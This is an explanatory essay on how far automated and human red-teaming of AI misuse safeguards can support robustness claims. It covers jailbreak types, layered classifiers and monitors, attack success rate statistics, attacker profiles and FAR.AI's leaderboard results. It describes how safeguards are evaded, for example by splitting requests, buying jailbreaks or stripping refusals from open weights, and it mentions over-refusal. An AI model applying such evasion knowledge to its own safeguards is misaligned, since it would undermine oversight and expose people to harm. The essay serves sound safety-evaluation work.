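# Whether automated red-teaming results can support claims of robustness to misuse

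## Misuse safeguards and how they are tested

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers use to keep users from getting help with serious harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, banning accounts and limiting access. Developers test these safeguards by attacking them. Software now does much of this testing, a practice called automated red-teaming, because it can launch thousands of attacks in the time a person takes to write one.

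A model can resist thousands of automated attacks, allowing its developer to publish a low success rate, yet a skilled and patient person may still get past its safeguards after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.) This raises the question of what a developer can justifiably claim from a low success rate.

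A misuse robustness claim is a statement that safeguards hold against specified attackers, for specified harms, up to a specified level of attacker effort. Nobody can check the claim if any of these is missing.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm. It differs from an accident, in which the model does damage its user never wanted, and from prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks a model working for someone else by hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates its misuse testing on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks, because harm in those areas could be especially large.

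Misuse should be judged by uplift, meaning how much the model increases a malicious person's chance of causing harm compared with working without it. A summary found in any textbook gives almost no uplift, but step-by-step help with troubleshooting a failed experiment may give a lot.

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, which makes it hard to separate misuse from legitimate use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited and debugging is benign. Breaking into a network to test its defences is high-risk dual use, since a hired tester and a criminal take much the same steps and differ only in whether they are authorised. A text filter cannot verify authorisation, which is one reason developers also control who has access.

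### One request and the layers it meets

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes layered safeguards for three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's policy forbids someone with an ordinary account from asking Sol to find weaknesses in a company's live network and chain them into a working intrusion.

The first barrier is the model's training. OpenAI trains the GPT-5.6 models to withhold content that violates its biological, chemical and cybersecurity policies, and to resist attempts to trick them. This training should be enough to make them refuse a plainly worded request for such content.

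If the user disguises the request well enough that Sol starts to answer, activation classifiers can still stop the answer. These are smaller AI systems that use Sol's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, to sort material into categories such as harmful and harmless. If the activation pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the text, then either blocks it or lets it resume. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers for each one, and only Sol and Terra have them.

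A two-tier monitor also scans conversations with all three models. In the first tier, a fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to the second tier, a slower language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. The monitor is stricter than the model's training, so it also blocks some dual-use help that the model might give, such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities.

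A patient user might split the intrusion into pieces that each look harmless, so OpenAI also reviews accounts, which can reveal repeated attempts at the same forbidden goal even if no single message does. It may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, cut off the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. When people use the model through another company's product, that company can attach an identifier to each person's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person without shutting down the product.

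The user may be a legitimate tester. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals verify their identity and receive more permissive settings, and a parallel programme for vetted biology organisations. These users are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain blocked. Verified accounts are also a new target, because anyone who takes one over faces fewer restrictions than an unverified user. This is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

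Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a strategy that developers are adopting to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. How much it helps depends on whether the layers miss the same requests. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and the misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same disguise works against every layer, one in ten still does. For this reason, OpenAI trains its refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

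Anthropic uses similar safeguards. It screens both inputs and outputs with classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about what is allowed. It also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts, vets some users for less restricted access, and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new attacks.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts misuse safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep the person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. Testing before release can provide little evidence about whether maintenance safeguards work.

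To interpret a test result, readers need to know which safeguards were active. OpenAI runs one of its evaluations on the model alone, without the production classifiers, and another on all the safeguards together, so the two results measure different things.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary in what they unlock. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a zone it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

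Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak work at AISI, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. He explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a single toxic output is embarrassing, but a universal jailbreak repeatedly produces harmful and accurate information across the many exchanges that a real project needs.

Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks mainly because harmful projects take many exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn has to do more work, gets worse results from the model and gives monitors another chance to notice each time, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. OpenAI similarly expects an attacker working on biology to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the project. A universal jailbreak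 can also spread, so one person's work may serve many attackers.

The argument holds only where harm takes many steps. If a single answer creates most of the danger, a narrow jailbreak is enough. Anthropic allows for this in its draft jailbreak severity scale. Broader jailbreaks get a higher grade, but the company can also raise the grade of a narrow, unreliable one, for instance if it has exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

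Some jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards but produce answers too muddled to help anyone. When OpenAI finds a universal jailbreak, it therefore measures how well the jailbroken model still performs on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

### Attack success rate

The usual summary of an automated test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. This definition leaves open what to count.

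Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests, and six attempts succeed, four on one request and one each on two others. The attack success rate (ASR) is 3% per attempt (6 of 200), but 30% per request (3 of 10) if a request counts as a success when any attempt at it succeeds. If none of the six successes came on a first try, a tester who tried each request only once would have reported 0%.

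Research papers commonly count success per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the fraction of requests for which at least one response, within the allowed number of tries, is counted as a success. That figure rises with the number of tries even if the attack gets no better. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, 90 tries succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula only illustrates the effect.

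Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the word "attack" in "attack success rate" misleading because papers usually count goals. Developers' usage also varies. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports successes per query for one automated attacker, the share of cybersecurity tasks completed for universal jailbreaks, and the defender's worst-case success rate, where higher is better, for its test of the model alone.

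Testing also requires a judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a human expert, a language model with scoring instructions, or a crude program that looks for phrases of refusal. The program counts any reply without such a phrase as a success, including nonsense. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little unless it is reported with its unit, its judge and the attacker budget, which is the number of queries and the time, money and skill the test assumes an attacker has.

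### The main kinds of test

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of prompts. Researchers share public benchmarks for this, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and developers also keep private sets. OpenAI builds one from difficult conversations in its own traffic. The attacks in a fixed set are not tailored to the defence under test. A fixed set is good for comparing two versions of a model and for detecting when a safeguard has got worse, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker changes approach after a refusal.

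In automated search, software tries an input, scores the reply, changes the input based on the score and repeats until the budget runs out. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against a particular defence, whether by a program or a person.

In a third approach, developers train a model to be the attacker. OpenAI built GPT-Red this way, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models and is rewarded for causing genuine failures, while the defenders are rewarded for resisting. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, so its failure to break a model is weaker evidence about other risks, such as weapons advice. In an earlier project, OpenAI used one model to generate examples of forbidden advice and trained a second to extract each of them. This was meant to produce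 varied attacks, because an attacker that repeats one successful trick leaves the rest of the defence untested.

In human red-teaming, people adapt their attacks to the system's responses. OpenAI hired four private organisations to red-team GPT-5.6. Several of their testers had developed their methods over earlier launches, and the organisations combined expert effort with automated tools. The testers had grey-box access, meaning inside information or relaxed limits that ordinary users lack. They could read the chain of thought that the safety reasoner writes before its verdict and see the classifiers' labels in real time, whereas a real attacker has to guess at both.

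Bug bounties pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part. Anthropic has since added a more open but unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks. A bounty may receive few reports because the safeguards are strong or because the most skilled researchers declined the terms.

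Government institutes also test safeguards, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Developers give them early access, and AISI also had extensive grey-box access in its work on GPT-5.6. Because the institutes do not sell the product, their findings have a credibility that a developer's own tests lack.

### System cards and safety cases

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, testing and safeguards. Outsiders depend on it because they seldom see the tests themselves, but it is selective. OpenAI says the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. The internal report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation informed the decision to release the model.

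A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a model card, which can list results without explaining what they add up to, a safety case has to connect each result to its conclusion. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example for misuse. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then feeds that estimate into a model of how far such obstacles would deter real attackers. This produces an estimate of risk, which the developer compares with a threshold. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, for instance with results from a jailbreak bounty, and has to strengthen the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

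## Deciding which attackers the claim covers

A misuse robustness claim has to specify an attacker, a harm and a level of effort, because changing any of the three can change the result. A professional may need only an afternoon to bypass a safeguard that stops a curious student, and a model that reveals nothing about nerve agents may still help someone break into a hospital's network.

Measured attack success depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks whether success within five tries or within 100 better reflects the time and money an attacker can sustain. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 5% within five tries and about 63% within 100. Choosing between these figures requires an assumption about who the attacker is. Zhang concludes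 that nobody can reliably interpret a result unless the assumed attacker is stated, and that two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

### A ladder of attackers

Zhang describes an attacker by skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has tiers, which range from under $1,000 to over $10 million for money and from under a day to more than six months for time.

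*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only projects longer than two weeks as misuse attempts. The research organisation RAND, whose attacker tiers Zhang reviews, describes a lone professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The table draws on these figures, but the placement of each attacker is a judgement.

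| Attacker | Skill | Time | Money | Access | What they want from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Types plain requests | Under a day | Under $1,000 | One ordinary account | An answer to a dangerous question |
| Persistent novice | Basic technical background; rewords and retries | Weeks to months | Under $30,000 | Ordinary accounts, replaced after bans | Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting |
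| Copier of published jailbreaks | A novice who can find and adapt other people's methods | Days to find a method, then weeks to use it | Under $30,000, including any jailbreak bought | Ordinary accounts with several developers | The novice's guidance, without the refusals |
| Skilled jailbreaker | Expert at getting past safeguards, often with no knowledge of weapons | A few weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many accounts and custom software | A reusable method to use, publish or sell |
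| Domain expert | Advanced training in biology, chemistry or hacking | Months | $1,000 to $1 million | A professional laboratory, perhaps a verified account | Help with the few steps they cannot do |
| Organised group | Divides work between jailbreakers and domain experts | Months | $50,000 to $10 million | Bought or stolen accounts, its own equipment | Long projects, or many attacks at once |
| State | Specialists in most fields | Over six months | Over $10 million | Its own laboratories, insiders, perhaps a stolen copy of the model | Rare expertise, speed or scale |

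The order is rough because an attacker can be strong in one attribute and weak in another. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but considerable domain knowledge and patience. A virologist may be worse at jailbreaking than someone who knows no virology. So even if a test shows that skilled jailbreakers cannot extract a full set of weapons instructions, a virologist might still extract the two answers she lacks.

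The ladder also assumes that the attacker reaches the model through the developer's service. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a technically able person can switch off the external filters and train away the refusals. Anyone who receives the altered copy then faces no safeguards.

### How developers choose

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026. The developer Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Meta referred to low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

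In biology, OpenAI considers two kinds of attackers for GPT-5.6. Novices might use the model to obtain or make a known biological or chemical weapon, and experts might use it to create, modify and deploy known biological threats. The company is also preparing for models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

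In cybersecurity, OpenAI starts from three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It thinks mid-tier states, cyber terrorists and criminal operations could attempt these but lack the skills, staff or money to succeed. It designs its safeguards to keep the model from supplying what they lack. It also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking poorly defended targets indiscriminately. Including a state in a threat model doesn't mean anyone has tested the safeguards with a state's resources.

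Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judges that the model meets the lower threshold, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet CB-2, which would require it to functionally replace the rare expert talent needed for new weapons. Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background, and a moderately resourced team with expert backing as an example of the CB-2 threat. Zhang found no comparable description of a cyber attacker in the policy.

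Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyber. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' policies, takes the first phrase to imply roughly the same expertise as Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds. That reading is generous because resources and expertise are different. A trained virologist with no budget, for example, has expertise but few resources.

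The focus on novices in biology is widely shared. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, firms and biosafety specialists think a model reaches a critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need to create a biological threat. The Forum says information alone may not be enough, since the person still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It also says that crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

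As models improve, it will be harder to justify limiting the claim to novices. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 also fell short of CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Once a model can help well-resourced teams, a claim that covers only novices leaves out people with both the motive and the means to attack the safeguards.

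Capability thresholds describe who would gain from an unprotected model, but a misuse robustness claim has to describe who could get past the protection, and they may be different people. A biology novice who gains the most from the model might never devise a jailbreak, yet could use one that a hobbyist devised for fun. A developer that uses the same actor in its robustness claim as in its capability threshold risks testing against the wrong attacker.

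The claim also has to identify the version of the product. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model.

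### When a narrow jailbreak is enough

OpenAI and Anthropic focus on universal jailbreaks because they expect serious harm to take many exchanges with the model. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in 2025, it expected weapons makers to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI says that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the effort required of a cyber attacker rises exponentially.

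How fast an attacker's effort grows with the length of a project depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a project takes *n* turns and each try at a turn gets past the safeguards with chance *q*. If the attacker can retry a blocked turn, the expected number of tries is *n*/*q*, which grows in proportion to *n*. If one block forces the attacker to start again, the chance of finishing a run is *q*^*n*, so the expected number of runs is 1/*q*^*n*, which grows exponentially with *n*. With 50 turns and a 90% chance at each, an attacker who can retry needs about 56 tries on average, while one who must restart finishes about one run in 194.

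OpenAI's cost argument therefore relies on refusals having consequences, such as a ban that makes the attacker lose an account and the work in progress. Testing prompts one at a time doesn't measure these consequences. Clymer and colleagues propose a separate test in which a second red team tries to get around identity checks and bans, so that the developer can add the time this takes to its estimate of an attacker's effort.

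A jailbreak is usually called "narrow" if it unlocks few kinds of task, regardless of how many turns it lasts. A jailbreak that works for only one type of intrusion, but works throughout it, gives an attacker attempting that intrusion everything he needs. OpenAI says it worries comparatively less about task-specific jailbreaks, but its reasoning applies only to those that fail after a turn or so.

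The argument is even weaker for domain experts, who need help with fewer steps. A novice might need 60 answers where a trained specialist needs three, and finding three narrow jailbreaks may be worth the effort. An attacker can also take blocked questions to another developer's model and use the well-defended one only for the rest.

How quickly an attacker could cause harm also matters. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. The developer in their example gives itself a month to respond to a new jailbreak, which they say would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

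After a dispute over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a severity scale under which a narrow jailbreak could still be rated serious. Its four axes are capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability (Quartz, 2026).

The many-turns argument is a good reason to look for universal jailbreaks first when the attackers are novices with long projects, but it doesn't justify ignoring narrow jailbreaks when the claim also covers domain experts or harms that take only a few answers.

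### When a skilled attacker publishes

Finding a universal jailbreak takes skill, but using one takes almost none. Clymer and colleagues' definition requires the procedure to be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

Suppose a skilled jailbreaker needs 80 hours to find a jailbreak. Until she posts it, a developer can reasonably argue that a novice would need at least as long and would probably give up. Once she posts it, a novice needs only the time it takes to find the post. The safeguards haven't changed, but the claim no longer holds for copiers, novices or even casual users who come across the post. It may also fail for domain experts and organised groups who had the knowledge to cause harm and lacked only a way past the refusals.

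Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find and share jailbreaks after release may not be misuse actors themselves. These people also don't have to publish their jailbreaks openly, since a novice can buy one. The developer in the paper's example therefore gives its red team a novice's budget to shop for jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks from black markets itself when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay.

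Patching the published version helps only partly. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how much attackers can build from public material. They collected methods mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts. Software then randomly combined the methods into 1,000 jailbreaks and tried them on four developers' models in mid-July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

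| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the first two models, public knowledge and a small budget were enough to find universal jailbreaks. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which skilled people built. A novice starting from forum posts would need more time, unless someone released such a toolkit. Expert guidance also made a large difference on Grok 4.5, where 77% of the guided combinations worked as universal jailbreaks, against about 6% of the random ones.

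A developer can make its claim conditional on no universal jailbreak being in circulation, and commit to watching for one. Or it can test as if one were already public and claim only what the remaining safeguards, such as account bans and access limits, would still prevent. The second claim is harder to support, but it can still hold after a jailbreak is published.

### Matching tests to attackers

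Clymer and colleagues say that for a red team's results to cover a group of attackers, the team's members should be more competent on average than those attackers, have at least the same resources and information, and have good reason to try hard. They recommend paying bonuses for success and excluding testers who hold shares in the developer, because they might prefer the model to pass.

Applied to the tests that developers commonly run, those conditions give roughly the following.

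| Test | Attackers it gives evidence about | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of harmful prompts | Casual users | Anyone who changes approach after a refusal |
| Automated combinations of published methods | Copiers, and novices who use the same tools | Methods that adapt to the model under attack |
| Automated search and trained attacker models | Persistent novices; skilled jailbreakers only if the software has matched them in a direct comparison | Kinds of attack at which the software is weak |
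| Hired human jailbreakers | Skilled jailbreakers, up to the hours and access the testers had | Longer efforts, and people with different skills |
| Red team that includes subject specialists | Domain experts | Specialists in other fields |
| Bug bounty | Skilled jailbreakers who accept the terms | Those who prefer to publish or sell |
| Government institute with grey-box access | Skilled jailbreakers with inside information, and in part organised groups | Long campaigns and illegal methods |
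| Test of bans and identity checks | Persistent novices and organised groups | Whether the model refuses |

None of these tests covers a government that can recruit an insider or steal the model. Protection against theft is a separate problem with its own tests.

If a weak attacker gets through, the developer should assume that stronger ones can too. If a strong attacker fails, weaker ones will probably also fail, provided that the strong attacker wanted the same help and tried for long enough. The developer learns little about stronger attackers when a weak one fails, which is what happens in most automated tests with low success rates.

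In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol using random or expert-guided combinations of published methods. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI could see how the safeguards reacted, and before launch OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so the two groups did not test quite the same system. The results are still compatible, because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target. Its result supports a claim about people who recombine published methods. AISI's result counts against extending that claim to skilled jailbreakers with inside information, and AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

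### Rewriting a vague claim

Anthropic writes in the summary of its Fable 5.1 card that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The statement is careful in reporting what the company found and specifying a severity, but to judge what it implies about misuse, a reader also needs to know who looked, for how long and with what access.

A weaker and more familiar sentence is "Our model has robust safeguards against biological misuse." A developer with suitable evidence could replace it with something like this, in which the model and all the figures are invented:

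> This claim covers a person who works alone for up to eight weeks and has an undergraduate science degree, no training in jailbreaking, ordinary accounts and less than $30,000. Until 31 December 2026, such a person will get useful answers from the public version of Model X to fewer than 10 of a fixed set of 100 requests. Biosecurity specialists chose the requests to represent a project to make a known pathogen. The claim assumes that no universal jailbreak for Model X is public or on sale at a price this person could afford. It does not cover skilled jailbreakers, trained biologists, organised groups or users with verified accounts.

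The limit of 10 requests makes sense for a novice, who needs most of the answers. For a trained biologist, the developer would have to identify the few answers that matter most and show that the safeguards block them.

The new version is longer and less flattering, but a critic can try to refute it. She could recruit people who fit the description and see whether any of them gets ten useful answers, or argue that the specialists chose unrepresentative requests. If someone posts a working universal jailbreak in November, the assumption fails, and the developer has to withdraw the claim until it has fixed and retested the safeguards.

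## Reading a low attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on its unit, judge and attacker budget, but also on the attacks and requests the tester chose, the model version and the active safeguards. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is a useful example of how much these choices matter, because its technical report describes most of them in detail.

### How FAR.AI ran its test

Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks: 23 core blocks that carry the harmful request and 44 that modify the attack. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team sampled them. Software spread the 1,000 random combinations evenly over the 23 core blocks, and one experienced red-teamer built the 500 expert-guided ones from blocks that tend to work in practice.

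The team tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five fields. Half were narrow technical questions about information that is dangerous in itself, and two outside specialists reviewed each one. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Running every combination on every request against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team narrowed the combinations down in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept it in any field where it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests, where it again had to succeed on half. The last stage used all 72 requests, and the team applied the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak only at that stage.

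Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs an expensive search against the live system. Some combinations included follow-up messages, but they wrote these in advance. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

Testing found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It found none in biology even for the two weak models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave gives some reasons for the biology result: developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer there than in chemistry.

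FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once", but the technical report supports a narrower claim. A combination that produced harmful answers to three of the first eight requests dropped out of the funnel and never appeared in the count. In a separate test with no jailbreak, the judge counted Sol's answer to one of 36 technical cyber requests as harmful.

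### How each choice moves the rate

In that separate test, the team put each plain request to the model ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies passed the judge. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests (8%) and none of the 180 openly harmful ones, for a combined rate of 4%. Gleave says the difference between the sets nearly vanishes once an attacker uses a jailbreak, so a low rate on openly harmful requests is little evidence that the safeguards would stop someone trying to get around them.

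An attack success rate depends on how many attempts it covers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores chemical and biological safeguards by the chance that a single attempt breaks them. In November 2026 the chemical figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 15 attempts would be about 19% and 59%, respectively. The tracker scores prompt injection by the chance of a break within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so its figures for different hazards may not be directly comparable. iAfrica also reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, which a one-attempt score cannot measure.

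Even exact counts can leave the success rate per response unknown. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not say how many were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

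FAR.AI had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each reply on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. Gleave says that checking only for a refusal has become unreliable, because OpenAI trains its models to give a safe partial answer instead.

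FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand. After they rechecked the disagreements, the automated judge agreed with their labels on 89% of the replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. With those error rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%, because the judge misses many jailbreaks. A true rate of 1% would be measured as about 3%, because false alarms outnumber misses when attacks rarely work.

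The judge's misses make FAR.AI's 75% bar much harder to reach. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes evenly across requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of them to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so one that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. The misses are probably not spread evenly, since a strong jailbreak tends to produce fuller replies that are easier to recognise. The expert's combinations also reached the bar in biology ten times on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

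The judge's miss rate is uncertain. For the two weaker models in the sample, the team chose replies so that the judge had labeled about half of them successes. In a full run, where failed attacks are more common, the judge would probably miss a larger share of the real jailbreaks. The staff found no real jailbreaks among the 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so they could not measure a miss rate for the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the count of jailbreaks may be too low, but argue that the errors do not change the ranking.

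None of the three checks tests whether the answer is correct. Gleave cites ETH Zurich research in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and later Anthropic work in which that loss nearly disappeared in newer models. He concludes that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken models being less capable.

A result for one model version is a poor guide to the next, which may be more or less robust. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared, but the counts in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The date of the test matters too, because a developer can retune its classifiers without renaming the model.

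FAR.AI attacked the models through their developers' ordinary programming interfaces, with the developers' filters in place. Fable 5's interface blocked every plain harmful request before the model generated anything. Sol's interface blocked most such requests in biology and cyber but no more than 20% in the other fields. Fable 5's clean result may therefore owe a lot to its filters, so it is weak evidence about what the model would do for someone with a vetted account and looser filters.

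A system that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and switched him to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a developer can't improve its score just by blocking more.

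### What zero successes can show

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no try succeeds, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

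FAR.AI made 1,000 random-search attempts on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. If we ignore any successes the judge missed, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. With more than 100 million possible combinations, a rate of 0.3% would mean that around 300,000 work.

An attacker can also try more than once. If a test of *n* tries had no successes and the true success rate equals the 95% upper bound, the chance of at least one success in *N* further tries is 1 − 0.05^(*N*/*n*). For 500 further tries after a test of 1,000, that chance is 78%.

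| Independent tries with no success | Upper bound per try | Highest chance of a success in 50 further tries | Highest chance in 500 further tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The 78% chance of a successful attack is the worst case consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence, and the real chance may be zero. But a developer that wants to claim an attacker would fail needs the worst case to be small. To keep it at 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed attempts, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 500 attempts, that is about 29,000.

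A "try" here is a new combination of building blocks, which the attacker must test on several requests to know whether it works. Someone who screened 500 combinations on eight requests each would send 4,000 harmful requests and might lose a few accounts. The statistics don't include these requests or any lost accounts.

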